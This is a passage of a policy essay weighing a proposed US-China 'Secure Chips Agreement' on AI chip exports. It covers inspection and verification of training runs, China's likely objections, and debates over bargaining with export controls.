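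Checking safety is harder than finding missing chips. Under Belfield's standards, developers would report large training runs in advance, assess their risks, protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it. Inspectors would need records of chip use, access to the models and occasional visits to the largest data centers. To protect trade secrets, Belfield would limit the visits to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

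In China, inspectors would also have to count Huawei's chips, which Belfield's initial register would not include. Otherwise a laboratory could follow every rule on its Nvidia chips and still train a dangerous model on undeclared Huawei Ascend chips. The Huawei cluster that DeepSeek reportedly plans would be large enough to train such a model.

China has several reasons to refuse. The first three steps would look to it like tighter controls. Only the fourth offers China anything, so it would have to trust the US not to stop after the third. Chips that need outside permission to run would also confirm its fear that chips could be shut down remotely. Belfield himself thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because the two countries are hostile, China objects to the controls and the US fears espionage. China's rivals would then decide whether it qualified for chips.

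American officials might refuse because they could not easily take the chips back. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Belfield replies that AI chips go out of date so quickly that a country needs a steady supply of new ones to stay at the frontier. American companies might also object to inspections of their own data centers, as American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

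Belfield argues that the agreement would not be especially hostile to China, because the controls in place when he wrote cut off its access completely, while his plan offers a way to regain it. This argument is weaker now than in 2024 because Washington has since offered H200s without asking for any safety commitment, so the agreement could now look like an added condition. Belfield also considered smuggling relatively small, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimates.

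Governments could start the register and random checks soon, but verifying safety would take longer. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call the science of verification "nascent". The IAEA, founded in 1957, took more than a decade to settle its model agreement on inspections. A similar delay would make the Secure Chips Agreement useless against a danger that arrives by 2030.

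### Whether to bargain with the controls

The Secure Chips Agreement assumes that China would make commitments in exchange for chips. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Limiting training would be a major sacrifice for China, so it would probably promise to do so only in return for something valuable. Liang Wenfeng's complaints suggest that Chinese laboratories value chips.

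Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls will stay valuable, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs. It also says Washington's reversals make it hard for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It proposes supplementing chip controls with limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on who can use powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. An adversary would find it harder to evade all of these at once. But these measures would still deny China access, so they would do little for trust.

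The point about efficiency is weaker than it sounds, because better algorithms also help the country with more chips, and if the controls are losing value, that is a reason to trade them soon. The point about allies is stronger. If the Dutch government supported a ban that cost ASML billions, and Washington then traded the ban for soybean purchases, the Dutch would be furious and less likely to join the next ban.

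Bargaining over the controls also makes it easier to argue that they were never about security. The H200 sales support this suspicion. The United States collects its 25% through a tariff, but chips imported for American data centers, research and many other domestic uses are exempt (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the United States to foreign buyers. Officials who thought H200s would strengthen China's military would have little reason to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the price.

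But governments trade real security measures for other security measures. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States destroyed weapons it had deployed to defend Europe, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many. Trading the American missiles away did not mean they had been useless. Allowing chip sales to China in exchange for inspected limits on AI training would be a similar bargain, but allowing them in exchange for revenue is not.

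The United States has not tried such a bargain. It kept the controls out of the September 2026 talks and asked for no safety commitments in return for the H200. To strike a bargain, it would have to offer something that Beijing wants. H200s are apparently not enough. Chipmaking machines might be, but they would keep working if China broke the deal. Rented computing power is easier to trade in small steps. Washington could allow more each time China carried out a commitment that inspectors could check, and either side could stop without losing much.

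For now, Beijing rejects any slowdown. Leicht and Singer think this may change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.
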